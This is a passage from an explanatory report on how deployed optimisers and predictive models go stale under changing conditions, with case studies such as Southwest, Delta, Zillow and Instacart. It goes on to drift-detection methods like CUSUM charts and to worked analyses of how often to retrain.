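General Electric wrote a patch to let the software handle past changes. Watterson said at the hearing on 9 February 2023 that the fix would go live the next day, according to CNN's *Senators grill Southwest about Christmas meltdown* (2023). Southwest also set up a reserve of extra staff to help with crew recovery at the first sign of a backlog, gave crews more ways to report electronically, and reorganised the teams that had stopped communicating with each other. If the bottleneck was entering changes, the extra staff and electronic reports may have mattered as much as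 the patch.

Almost three years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) waived the last $11 million of Southwest's penalty because the airline had spent $112.4 million on its operations centre, including new optimisers for aircraft and crew recovery. Among the ten largest US carriers, Southwest ranked sixth for punctuality and eighth for completed flights in 2022, and third in both in the first nine months of 2025. The department attributed the improvement to the investment.

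The rankings are weak evidence that the new optimisers are better. The 2022 figures include the collapse, so almost any later year would look better. Watterson also told the Senate that Southwest had ranked third for punctuality in January 2023, before the software fix went live and most of the money was spent. The new optimisers may well be better, but only another storm that closes two large crew bases at once would test them under the conditions in which the old ones failed.

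### Delta, July 2024

Delta Air Lines had a similar failure without a storm. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world, including many of Delta's. After Delta restarted its systems, one of its crew-tracking tools could not process the backlog of changes. The airline kept cancelling flights for days after most competitors had recovered, and its staff had to do much of the crew assignment by hand.

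As at Southwest, the record of where crews were went out of date, but in a different way. Southwest's schedulers fell behind gradually while the software kept running, so there was no clear moment to stop trusting it. Delta's systems crashed, which was obvious, but restarting them did not update the records with what had happened in the meantime, so the software could be running again long before its records were correct.

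Delta put its losses at hundreds of millions of dollars. The evidence on the cause is weaker than for Southwest because most of it comes from companies in a legal dispute. Delta blamed CrowdStrike for the disruption, while CrowdStrike argued that Delta's own systems and decisions had made its recovery slower than other airlines'. Both could be partly right, since the update stopped Delta's flights and the crew backlog helps to explain the slow recovery.

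### Zillow Offers, 2021

Zillow, an American property website, used to run a business called Zillow Offers, which bought homes from their owners, renovated them and resold them. The company decided how much to offer using software that forecast what a home would sell for several months later. In 2021, house prices rose much faster than usual and then slowed, and Zillow found that it had bought many homes for more than it now expected to get for them.

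Zillow also could not renovate homes as quickly as it bought them, because builders were in short supply. In October 2021 it stopped making new offers because of this backlog. In November it announced it would close its home-buying business, and it wrote down the value of its unsold homes by hundreds of millions of dollars. Its chief executive said house prices had proved much harder to predict than the company had expected.

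An invented example shows how the two problems combine. A company can buy a home that would sell today for 400,000. Prices are rising by 4,000 a month, renovation and sale take four months, and owning the home costs 2,000 a month. The renovation adds as much value as it costs. The company expects to sell for 416,000 and to spend 8,000 on holding costs, so it offers 404,000 to make a profit of 4,000.

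| Price trend after purchase | Result if sold after 4 months | Result if sold after 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 4,000 a month | +4,000 | +12,000 |
| Stays flat | −12,000 | −20,000 |

While prices are rising, a shortage of builders makes the company richer, because each month of delay adds more to the price than to the costs. Its accounts would look better than planned even if its estimate of renovation times were badly out of date. Once prices stop rising, the same delay adds 8,000 to a loss of 12,000.

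People may also have contributed to Zillow's losses. Press reports at the time described managers and staff changing the software's recommended offers, often upwards, because the company wanted to buy more homes. In the example, someone who raised the offer by 10,000 to win the sale would increase the loss from 20,000 to 30,000. No one could tell from the final figure how much of the loss came from the price forecast, the builders or the higher offer.

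Zillow's published accounts are good evidence of how much it lost, although a write-down is partly an estimate of sales that have not happened yet. They are weaker evidence of the cause, because a company can more easily admit that its forecast failed in an extraordinary market than that it decided to overpay. Some of Zillow's competitors kept buying homes in the same market, which suggests that the change in prices was not the whole explanation. The people who decided how fast to buy also contributed to the mistake, which the common summary "the algorithm failed" leaves out.

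### Instacart's empty shelves, 2020

Instacart sends shoppers to supermarkets to collect groceries for its customers. One of its models predicts whether an item will be on the shelf when the shopper arrives, and its predictions affect what customers can order and which substitutes they see. In March 2020, people began stockpiling goods such as toilet paper, and the model's accuracy fell sharply.

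This was abrupt concept drift, because the same shop, product and time of day now corresponded to an empty shelf. The engineers changed the model to rely on a shorter, more recent stretch of data, so that the weeks before the pandemic influenced its predictions less.

Instacart's shoppers record which items they cannot find, so the company can compare predictions with results within hours, which gave it an advantage over the other companies. Zillow had to wait months to learn what a home would sell for. Fast feedback limits how long a model's errors can go unnoticed, though it does not prevent the model from going out of date.

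The account comes from interviews with Instacart staff, and the company did not publish the underlying data or say what the errors had cost. Ordinary retraining would have included more pandemic data every week, and the account does not show how quickly the model would have recovered that way without the change.

### The drinks maker and the holiday labels

A much-repeated story about a drinks company's AI system comes from a March 2026 CNBC report on the risks of automated systems. According to the Romanian news site Știrile ProTV, which retells the CNBC report, the system did not recognise the company's new holiday labels and treated the unfamiliar packaging as an error signal. It then kept triggering new production runs until the company had made several hundred thousand extra cans.

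The story comes from John Bruggeman, chief information security officer of CBTS, a technology services and consulting company. He did not name the drinks maker, and the story includes no date, cost or document that anyone could check. It also omits who noticed the extra cans and who stopped the machines.

The failure is still plausible. Suppose a factory has to make 10,000 cans for an order, and a camera counts the finished cans by their labels. If the camera cannot read the holiday design, the count stays at zero and the software keeps scheduling more production. Only the label is new, so this is virtual drift, and it leads to a stale state because the factory's record of its stock is wrong. Events like those in the story could also have happened in other ways.

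The drinks maker's case deserves less weight than Southwest's. Other articles that repeat it add no evidence, because they all go back to the same remark. If the company gave its own account, the fault might turn out to be different, such as a setting that someone forgot to change when the new labels arrived.

### How often does this happen?

These cases can help explain why optimisers fail when conditions change, but they cannot show how often. They are known because something went badly wrong, and even a complete list of failures would leave out the optimisers that kept working, just as a list of plane crashes leaves out the flights that landed.

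Southwest's history shows how much such a list leaves out. The airline completed 99.1% of its flights in the fourth quarter of 2022 before the storm, according to Watterson, and its crew software had handled several earlier disruptions. Those successes are on record only because people asked about them after the later failure. Murray's testimony gives the closest thing to a rate, an average of one major operational failure every 18 months since 2011. But that figure covers only one airline and includes breakdowns with different causes, such as an IT failure in 2016.

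Some failures are also much easier to see than others. Two million stranded passengers attract journalists and senators, and a listed company has to report a large write-down. But a factory that runs its reactor a few degrees from the best temperature for a year may lose a lot of money without outsiders, or perhaps even its own staff, finding out. Public cases therefore over-represent sudden, dramatic changes and large consumer businesses, and probably under-represent slow losses and outdated objectives, which an optimiser's own reports can hide, as in the warehouse example.

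Companies hide many failures of deployed optimisers, which makes these failures look rarer than they are. But reporters and vendors may also blame "the algorithm" for losses caused more by managers, suppliers or the weather, which makes them look more common.

To estimate how often its optimiser fails when conditions change, a company would have to record every disruption as it happens, including those the software handles well. Each record would need to show what changed, whether staff used the optimiser's plan, and how much better a plan based on current information would have done. An airline with ten years of such records could calculate what share of storms its crew software had failed to handle, at least for the kinds of storm the airline had already experienced.

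## How can operators tell that an optimiser has fallen behind?

A company can rarely see how much better a plan based on current information would have done, because nobody made that plan. It has to rely on indirect signals, mainly changes in the optimiser's inputs, forecast errors, a gap between the predicted and realised value of the objective, the age of the data and the plan, and outcomes outside the objective, such as overtime, cancellations and complaints.

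### Which signal reveals which fault

Operators can check inputs quickly because they don't have to wait for a result. But inputs can look normal during real drift, as with the clogged heat exchanger, and then only the forecast errors show it. Forecast errors can also miss problems. The shop that sold out every week, for example, had a perfect sales forecast.

The gap between predicted and realised objective value can reflect errors at any stage, from the input records to the final result. When the invented workshop planned with an old roster, it expected to earn 2,600 but earned 2,000. A small shortfall is normal even if nothing has changed, because an optimiser picks the option its model rates highest, and overrated options are more likely to be picked. Operators therefore need to compare the gap with its usual size.

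The useful measure of a record's age is the time between an event and its entry in the system. In the hypothetical storm in which schedulers fell behind, a clock showing the age of the oldest unentered change would have given them many hours of warning. How quickly a plan goes out of date depends on how fast conditions change. If there are two material changes an hour on average, a two-hour-old plan has about a 2% chance of still being current.

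| Signal | Stale state | Stale model | Objective drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | Sometimes, if a record freezes or jumps | An early hint, but misses changes that leave the inputs alone | No |
| Forecast errors | Sometimes, if the forecast uses the wrong record | Yes, once outcomes arrive | No |
| Predicted against realised objective | Often, because staff cannot carry out the plan | Often, unless refitting hides it | No |
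| Age of data and plan | Yes, and early | Only a reason to check | Only a reason to review old weights |
| Outcomes outside the objective | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, but slowly and without showing the cause |

Inputs, forecast errors and the objective gap can all look normal under objective drift because none of them measures what a result is worth. For example, the warehouse with the outdated late-order penalty can predict a cost of 5,000 and then record a cost of 5,000, because both figures use the same penalty. A shortage that changes the true cost of delay may also change the pattern of orders and set off an input alarm, but the alarm won't show that the penalty is outdated.

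People's choices can be an earlier sign than complaints that the optimiser has fallen behind. If managers keep paying for overtime that the optimiser advises against, they probably value prompt delivery more than its weights reflect. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) develops a formal version of this idea, using a series of decisions to estimate how the preferences behind them change. The decisions have to come from people, since the optimiser's own choices would only reveal the weights already coded into it.

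### False alarms from changed inputs

Input monitors compare recent data with a reference set and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested five of them on census records with 14 variables. In one experiment, each day's batch came from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false.

The population stability index, a measure common in credit scoring, sorts values into bins and compares the share in each. With 50 records a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days; with 200, it did so on an average of 1.6 days. Fifty records spread over ten bins leave only about five in each, so chance alone changes the shares a lot. A kernel-based test, maximum mean discrepancy, almost never gave a false alarm, but it also detected almost none of the changes that Singh made to people's ages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did best, giving few false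 alarms and detecting drift on up to 90% of the days when it was present.

These results come from one dataset and five random seeds, and one conclusion looks doubtful. Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when a monitor runs many tests, substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show that, at each batch size, the number of false alarms was the same with and without it. The effect of small batches on the stability index is still large enough to take seriously, especially for a company that monitors each shop or machine separately.

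### Adding up forecast errors

One large forecast error may be chance, but a run of moderate errors in the same direction usually has a cause. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, finds such runs by adding errors together. Let $e_t$ be the error in period $t$, actual minus forecast, divided by the standard deviation of the errors in normal times. If the errors normally average zero, the chart keeps two totals, which both start at zero:

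$$C^+_t = \max(0,\; C^+_{t-1} + e_t - k), \qquad C^-_t = \max(0,\; C^-_{t-1} - e_t - k).$$

The first total grows when results are above forecast and the second when they are below. The chart subtracts the allowance $k$ from each total at every step so that ordinary noise doesn't accumulate, and it raises an alarm when either total exceeds a threshold $h$. According to the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026), the best allowance is half the shift operators want to detect, because no other chart with the same false-alarm rate then detects that shift sooner on average. For a shift of one standard deviation, $k$ is 0.5, and a common threshold is 5.

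Suppose a shop forecasts demand of 100 units a week, with a standard deviation of 30. From week 4, average demand rises to 130, but the forecast stays the same.

| Week | Demand | Error $e_t$ | Upper total $C^+_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 112 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 97 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 139 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 121 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 148 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 133 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 109 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
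| 9 | 154 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 142 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| 11 | 136 | 1.2 | 5.4 |

The alarm comes in week 11, the eighth week of higher demand. A Shewhart chart would not have raised one, because it reacts only to individual errors beyond three standard deviations, and no error reached two.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of observations before each chart raises an alarm, with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ for the CUSUM.

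| Shift, in standard deviations | CUSUM | Shewhart chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The Shewhart chart is faster only for very large shifts, and the chapter notes that engineers often run both charts together.

### From observations to days

How good these figures are depends on how often results arrive and how long they take. For example, a plant might measure product quality every hour but wait a day for the laboratory result, and a shop might check its forecasts weekly but make them four weeks ahead.

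| | Plant, hourly data | Shop, weekly data |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | 19 days | 8.9 years |
| Average time to find a one-standard-deviation shift | 10 hours | 10 weeks |
| Wait for the outcome | 1 day | 4 weeks |
| Total time to the alarm | about 34 hours | about 14 weeks |

The plant waits longer for laboratory results than it does to collect enough data to detect a shift, so a faster test would help it more than a better detector. A home-buying company that checks weekly but learns each sale price after four months would need more than six months to notice the same shift.

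A lower threshold detects a shift sooner but causes more false alarms. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) calls a detector perfect only if it has neither false alarms nor delay, and treats the choice of threshold as a trade-off between the two. With $k = 0.5$, lowering $h$ from 5 to 4 detects the shift about two observations sooner, but false alarms come every 168 observations, or once a week at the plant, instead of every 465.

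False alarms add up when a company monitors many products. If the shop monitors 1,000 products every week, it should expect about two false alarms a week, even at a threshold of 5. Raising the threshold to 9 would reduce this to about two a year across all the products, but a real shift in one product would take 18 weeks to find, plus the four-week wait.

### When textbook false-alarm rates fail

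The CUSUM figures assume that errors are independent and follow a normal distribution whose mean and spread the operator knows. Forecast errors are often not independent. Two four-week forecasts made a week apart share three weeks of demand, so an unusual week in that overlap affects both errors. Runs of errors in the same direction then occur without any lasting change in demand.

In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), the researchers set detector thresholds on shuffled data so that 5% of runs would give a false alarm. On two real data streams in their original order, the false-alarm rate was between 68% and 99%. Thresholds set on unshuffled data removed those alarms but left the detectors almost unable to find the errors that the researchers had introduced. Some of the alarms were reactions to other changes in the streams. The experiment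 could not separate these from the change under test, and an operator would have the same difficulty.

*What Changed?* (2026) compared drift detectors after tuning each one, where possible, to give no false alarms on unchanging data. DDM and EDDM, two widely used methods that track a classifier's mistakes, gave false alarms at every setting. Page–Hinkley, which is closely related to the CUSUM, avoided false alarms only at a threshold where it missed every change in one set of synthetic streams. ADWIN, which compares older and newer data within a window, missed 60% of those changes.

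The error-based detectors that passed this adjustment still raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. *What Changed?* counts these alarms as wrong signals to retrain, because the relation between inputs and outcomes had not changed. That standard is strict for an operator, since a cooling model that predicts badly in its first heatwave may well improve with data from the heatwave, even though the physics is the same.

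Published detection times also need careful reading. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) measures delay only for the changes that a detector finds, so it also reports the share of changes found. On delay alone, a detector that found one change in ten immediately and missed the other nine would have a perfect score. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts repeated alarms for one change separately from false alarms. Both kinds matter to the operator on duty, who has to investigate an alarm before knowing which kind it is.

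### How quickly do models age?

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how prediction errors grow with the time since training. They tested four standard methods (ridge regression, random forests, gradient boosting and a neural network) on 32 datasets covering flight delays, share prices, hospital waiting times and weather. For each of the 128 combinations of method and dataset, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time, they trained a model on a year of data ending on a random date, tested it at a random later time, and divided its mean squared error by the error at the time of training.

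The researchers report degradation in 91% of the combinations. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. On the same weather data, a neural network failed this way but a ridge regression stayed accurate for years. In other cases the typical error hardly changed but the spread of errors grew, so an operator who tracks only the average error would miss the degradation. Some errors rose and fell over the year, even where the data had no obvious seasonal pattern.

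It is easy to read too much into the 91% figure. The paper gives no threshold for how much worse a model had to become to count. Of the 32 datasets, 15 are US airports and 11 are shares in the S&P 500, so many of the 128 results are probably related. The researchers also left out datasets with abrupt changes, because they wanted to study how models age on data that looked stable. The figure is therefore weak evidence about storms, shortages or breakdowns. It also concerns predictions, not the decisions an optimiser would make with them.

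Vela and colleagues recommend measuring a deployed model's errors as often as possible instead of relying on input drift to trigger checks, since some models performed well despite large changes in the data and others failed on data that looked steady. This advice doesn't depend on their claim that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data, which is hard to accept literally. A fixed model gives the same answer to the same inputs however old it is, so its average error can rise and stay higher only if something about the data has changed, even if nobody can see the change in a plot.

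### A steady controller at the wrong setpoint

Below the optimiser, a plant's basic controllers hold temperatures, pressures and flows at the setpoints it has chosen. Engineers have a benchmark for how well they do this, usually called the Harris index. It starts from the delay before a controller's action has any effect. If opening a valve takes two minutes to change a temperature, no controller can remove a disturbance any sooner, so some variation is unavoidable. Harris and Seppala, in *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques*, give the index as

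$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2_{mv}}{\sigma^2_y},$$

where $\sigma^2_y$ is the actual variance of the temperature and $\sigma^2_{mv}$ is the smallest variance any controller could achieve. Zero is the best possible score, and a score near one means the controller could do much better.

If each random disturbance pushes the temperature up by one degree for four minutes before the controller removes it, the squared deviations add up to 4, one for each minute. The first two minutes were unavoidable, so the minimum is 2 and $\eta = 1 - 2/4 = 0.5$. Engineers who know the delay can estimate the index from routine operating data, so they can monitor hundreds of controllers with little effort and without disturbing the plant.

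The index measures variation around the setpoint, so it cannot show whether the setpoint is good. A reactor that should run six degrees hotter as its catalyst ages may stay exactly at its old temperature. In the earlier reactor example, that mistake costs 72 an hour while the controller's score remains perfect. Harris and Seppala mention a related case, in which the index is zero but the product still varies too much to meet its requirements. Retuning will not help then, so the process itself needs to change.

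A poor score against the minimum variance does not always mean a poor controller. Reaching that minimum may take violent valve movements that no operator would want, so some engineers compare controllers with a gentler target that they choose. Mallick and colleagues also point out that the original index applies only to a single loop without active limits. Optimisers often run a plant at its limits.

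For controllers that plan ahead with a model, Mallick and colleagues propose watching several measures together. Predictions can get worse without harming control, and a rising cost may only reflect colder weather. Their method collects features such as cost, demand and distance from limits in a vector $z$ and calculates its distance from a period of acceptable operation with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

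$$T^2 = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

Suppose heat demand and cost normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. On a very cold day both are two standard deviations above average, and $T^2$ is about 4. If cost is just as high on a mild day, when demand is two standard deviations below average, $T^2$ is 80. Separate checks on demand and cost would treat the two days alike. But $T^2$ still measures distance from past operation that somebody considered acceptable, so it can stay low after the operator's priorities have changed.

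### Measuring the loss from the decision

An alarm about data matters only if a different decision would now be better. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) illustrates this with a police force that divides a city into two districts with equal workloads. If calls double everywhere, any test will detect the change, but the boundary is still in the right place. If calls shift from one neighbourhood to another, the boundary may need to move even though the total is unchanged. Rising costs can also mislead, because a decision may cost more than before and still be the best. Conversely, when a new road opens, an old delivery route takes no longer than before, but another route may now be faster.

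Their method, RADAR, tests the optimality gap, the expected cost of the present decision minus that of the best decision under current conditions. It first works out which preferences would have made the present decision optimal under the old conditions. It then uses half of the recent data to find the best decision now, and the other half to compare the two. The split is necessary because a decision fitted to one set of data looks better on that set than it really is. RADAR raises an alarm if

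$$\frac{\sqrt{m}\,(\hat\Delta - \tau)}{\hat\sigma} > 1.64,$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the average estimated gap over $m$ comparison days, $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the daily differences, $\tau$ is the loss the operator will tolerate, and 1.64 limits false alarms to about 5% per test. If the old plan costs 80 a day more than the new one, the standard deviation is 200 and the operator tolerates 30, then 100 days of data give 2.5 and an alarm. With 25 days the result is 1.25, and the operator hears nothing.

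Zheng and colleagues report that RADAR separated harmful from harmless changes more reliably than methods that use only the data, in tests on synthetic problems, a partly synthetic capacity task and police-zone planning. RADAR assumes that the old decision was optimal at the time and is still feasible, so it does not apply to a crew plan that a storm has made impossible. It also holds the inferred preferences fixed during monitoring, which is reasonable for a test of changing conditions but means that it cannot detect objective drift.

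Two papers on finance also monitor losses from decisions. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) measures the loss from acting on estimated costs instead of actual costs. It uses only recorded costs and decisions, so an auditor needs no access to the software's internals. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) tracks the difference between its method's realised losses and those of a simpler baseline. A bad week in the market hurts both methods, so much of its effect cancels out. The comparison is harder outside trading. An airline, for example, can't run both methods through the same storm, so it would have to simulate what the baseline would have done.

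### Finding the cause after an alarm

The same rise in forecast errors at a shop can come from new customers, a promotion that nobody entered, or a scanner that counts some sales twice. Retraining suits the first case, but in the third it would train the model on the scanner's mistake. It makes sense to check the records against reality before changing the model, for example by counting the stock on a few shelves or phoning a few crews. The operator should also check whether staff carried out the plan, since even a good plan leaves a gap between expected and actual results if nobody follows it.

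If the records are right, the pattern of errors can help operators find the cause. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for supply-chain forecasts, shows which products and regions are affected. Errors in one region suggest a local cause, such as a new competitor, while errors that appear everywhere on the same day may come from a shared price file. Comparing the model's errors on similar inputs before and after the alarm helps to separate real from virtual drift. If a chiller model now fails on ordinary days that it used to predict well, the equipment has probably changed. If it fails only in unprecedented heat, engineers have no earlier days to compare and cannot yet tell whether the equipment has changed.

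The date of the change is a useful clue because people can check it against maintenance logs and supplier notices. A CUSUM roughly dates the change to when its total last rose from zero. In the shop example, this correctly gives week 4. In the worked example in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, however, the total leaves zero at the second observation although the change came at the eighth, so an engineer who searched the log only around the second would look in the wrong place.

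Some alarms correctly detect a change that isn't worth acting on. Chislett, Vallejos and colleagues (2024), in *AMUSE*, criticise detectors that prompt an update whenever they find drift, without considering the resources the update requires. If demand has doubled for a product that sells two units a month, the alarm may be correct, but updating the model may not be worth an afternoon of an analyst's time.

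If complaints or overtime have risen while the records, forecasts and plan all look sound, the most likely cause is the objective. Further tests on the optimiser's own data cannot confirm or rule this out, but a manager can compare last week's plan with one that has fewer late deliveries and a higher cost, and say which the company would now prefer.

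## How often should a model be updated, and what protects the operation in between?

Updating a model costs money even when the new version is better, because somebody has to collect and check the data, test the model and deal with any plans that change. Daily updates may cost a company more than they save, while yearly updates may leave it running on a badly outdated model for months. The best interval depends on how fast conditions change and in what pattern.

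### Steady drift

Suppose the best temperature for a reactor moves by $v$ degrees a day. Away from any limit, the loss grows with the square of the error, so $t$ days after an update the plant loses $\frac{1}{2}kv^2t^2$ a day, where $k$ is the curvature of its profit curve. If an update costs $c$ and the company updates every $T$ days, the average daily cost is

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \frac{1}{2}kv^2t^2\,dt = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{kv^2T^2}{6}.$$

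The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Their sum is lowest at

$$T = \left(\frac{3c}{kv^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With $c = 900$ and $kv^2 = 2.7$, the best interval is 10 days.

| Interval | Updates, per day | Drift loss, per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 180 | 11 | 191 |
| 8 days | 113 | 29 | 141 |
| 10 days | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| 12 days | 75 | 65 | 140 |
| 20 days | 45 | 180 | 225 |

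The company doesn't need to find the exact interval, since updating every 8 or 12 days costs less than 5% more than updating every 10. At the best interval, it always spends twice as much on updates as it loses to drift. A company with steady drift is therefore updating too rarely if its losses from outdated models exceed half of what it spends on updates.

If the drift speed doubles, $kv^2$ quadruples, but the best interval falls only to 6.3 days because of the cube root. Keeping the ten-day schedule would then cost 270 a day instead of 214. Steady drift is the easiest kind to predict. If engineers know that an ageing catalyst needs half a degree more every day, they can build that trend into the model and update it much less often.

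A new model may already be out of date when it goes live, because laboratory results, training and approval all take time. If this delay is $d$ days, the error is $v(t+d)$ and the average daily cost becomes

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{kv^2}{6}\left(T^2 + 3dT + 3d^2\right).$$

The last part, $\frac{1}{2}kv^2d^2$, does not depend on $T$, so no schedule can remove it. In the example it is 5.4 a day for a two-day delay and 135 a day for a ten-day delay, which equals the total daily cost of the best schedule with no delay. The delay also raises the cost of each interval. With a two-day delay, the best interval shortens to about 9 days and the total rises from 135 to 166.

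### Random and sudden change

Conditions may instead wander up and down at random. Movements in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the average squared error grows in proportion to time, as $s^2t$, where $s$ is the typical daily step. The average daily cost is then $c/T + ks^2T/4$, and the best interval is

$$T = 2\sqrt{\frac{c}{ks^2}}.$$

With $c = 900$ and $ks^2 = 36$, the best interval is again 10 days, but it halves to 5 if the typical step doubles. A delay of $d$ days adds $\frac{1}{2}ks^2d$ to the daily cost, or 36 for two days, and does not change the best interval. Engineers can't build a trend into the model here, because past movements don't help predict the next one.

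A fixed schedule suits rare, abrupt changes less well. Suppose a change occurs every 100 days on average and costs 200 a day until somebody updates the model. If each update costs 900, the best fixed interval is 30 days and the average cost is 60 a day. Updating only after an alarm, whether true or false, would cost 28 a day if the alarm detects each change after five days and gives one false alarm every 100 days. If false alarms come every 15 days, the cost rises to 79 a day. The alarm is cheaper than the schedule only if false alarms are at least 22 days apart on average, and how often they occur depends on settings such as the threshold of a CUSUM chart.

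### Can the loss ever disappear?

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, asked whether an operator who keeps learning can eventually do about as well as someone who knows every change in advance. They measure how much conditions change over $N$ periods by adding up the largest change in the cost function $f$ from each period to the next:

$$V_N = \sum_{t=2}^{N} \max_x |f_t(x) - f_{t-1}(x)|.$$

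If $V_N$ grows in proportion to time, no method can guarantee that the average loss falls to zero. If it grows more slowly than time, a simple method is enough. The operator runs a standard learning algorithm and restarts it every $\Delta$ periods, with no need to detect any change. The total loss is then at most

$$\left\lceil\frac{N}{\Delta}\right\rceil G(\Delta) + 2\Delta V_N,$$

where $G(\Delta)$ is the most the algorithm can lose within one interval compared with the best single decision for that interval. Longer intervals give the algorithm more data and reduce the first term. Shorter ones reduce the second, because a single decision has less time to go out of date. The choice resembles the one between 5 and 20 days for the reactor, except that a restart costs knowledge instead of money.

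The condition holds if changes are large but become rarer over time, or if they continue forever but keep getting smaller. It fails if, for example, a supplier's lead time changes by a similar amount every month indefinitely. Most operations probably face this kind of steady change, so they can aim for a small loss but not expect it to vanish. For a broad class of problems, Besbes and colleagues show that the best guaranteed average loss is of order $(V_N/N)^{1/3}$, so the average change per period has to fall to an eighth to halve the loss.

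The guarantee covers the worst pattern of change with a given total. A predictable pattern can be much easier to handle, as with the catalyst. The measure also counts a large change in full even if it affects only settings the plant would never use. Chen, Wang and Wang (2017), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under $L_{p,q}$-Variation Measures*, propose a measure that gives less weight to changes confined to short periods or to a small part of the possible decisions. Both papers assume convex cost functions, which have no false optima. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) drops this assumption but still requires the average change per period to shrink towards zero.

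### Schedules, alarms and learned policies

Experiments have given mixed results on whether retraining in response to alarms works better than retraining on a schedule. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated streams of 10,000 cases in which the relation between inputs and outcomes began to change halfway through. Each policy could retrain the model only 5, 10 or 20 times. One policy retrained at equal intervals, another whenever the recent error rate exceeded 27%, and a third whenever the ADWIN detector found a change. The table shows the share of correct predictions after the halfway point.

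| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal intervals | 70% | 71% | 56% |
| Error threshold | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| ADWIN | 61% | 55% | 58% |
| Never retrain | 49% | 50% | 53% |

The schedule clearly performed best under abrupt and gradual change. It did worse under recurring change, but that difference could be due to chance. ADWIN often missed gradual change. The threshold policy tended to react to noise, and when retraining was quick, it used up its whole retraining budget before the real change occurred.

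This result may be due more to the tuning than to alarms in general. The policy calculated its error rate from the last 200 cases, so chance alone would move the figure by about three percentage points, roughly the gap between the normal rate and the threshold. The fixed budget also made false alarms unusually damaging, because a policy that had used up its retrainings could never recover.

Dasari also found that slow retraining can disrupt a schedule. A new retraining could not begin until the previous one was in service, which took 520 steps in one setting. With a retraining due every 500 steps, every second one was skipped, so only about 10 of the 20 budgeted retrainings took place. After an abrupt change, the same delay raised the threshold policy's accuracy from 49% to 72%, because it kept the policy from wasting its budget early.

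When the model instead adjusted slightly after every case, all the policies did about equally well, including never retraining. The choice of schedule may still matter in other settings, because Dasari tested only a simple linear model that learned each outcome immediately.

AMUSE, which Chislett and colleagues presented in December 2024, is an early method for learning when to update a model. It simulates many possible courses of drift and uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that updates when the likely gain in accuracy outweighs a penalty for updating. The researchers tested it on 50 simulated histories of 500 periods each, scoring each policy by its accuracy summed over all periods, minus the penalty for each update. With a penalty of 0.1, never updating scored 264, updating every period 302, equally spaced updates 338, the alarm method DDM 340 and AMUSE 345.

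Equally spaced updates therefore achieved about 91% of AMUSE's improvement over never updating. However, the researchers set the number of these updates to match the average AMUSE chose, and a company would have to find a good number itself. AMUSE's lead also became less certain when its simulations underestimated the drift and left out sudden jumps. Alarms probably did better here than in Dasari's tests because each period had 10,000 cases, so chance moved the measured accuracy by only about half a point.

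Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, compare the cost of retraining directly with the cost of errors. Let $\alpha$ be the cost of one retraining divided by what it would cost to get every prediction in a period wrong. Let $L$ be the largest difference in error rate between two models trained one period apart. Over $H$ periods, the best number of retrainings is at most

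$$H - \sqrt{\alpha/L}.$$

Suppose a shop makes 1,000 predictions a week, each error costs 2, and retraining costs 3,000, so $\alpha = 1.5$. If the error rates of models trained a week apart differ by at most one percentage point, the bound is negative for a ten-week season, and the shop should not retrain. A new model could be at most ten weeks fresher than the old one and serve for at most ten weeks, so it could save at most 10 × 10 × 1% × 2,000 = 2,000, which is less than the cost of retraining.

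For less clear-cut cases, Regol and colleagues forecast how well the present model and future replacements will perform, and retrain if doing so lowers a cautious estimate of total cost. Their method had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets. On electricity-price data, it retrained 2.5 times on average when the retraining cost was low and 0.1 times when it was high. ADWIN alarms, which ignore cost, led to one retraining on average in both cases. When the retraining cost was low, the method still retrained less than half as often as the best schedule in hindsight, which had 5.6 retrainings.

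### The harm from updating too eagerly

A model that relies only on the latest data may follow noise. Suppose a shop's average demand rises by one unit a day, while daily sales vary around it with a standard deviation of 20. If the shop forecasts with the average of the last $w$ days, its data are about $w/2$ days old, so the forecast lags by $w/2$ units. Random variation adds an error of about $20/\sqrt{w}$. The combined error is smallest at

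$$w = \left(\frac{2 \times 20^2}{1^2}\right)^{1/3} \approx 9 \text{ days}.$$

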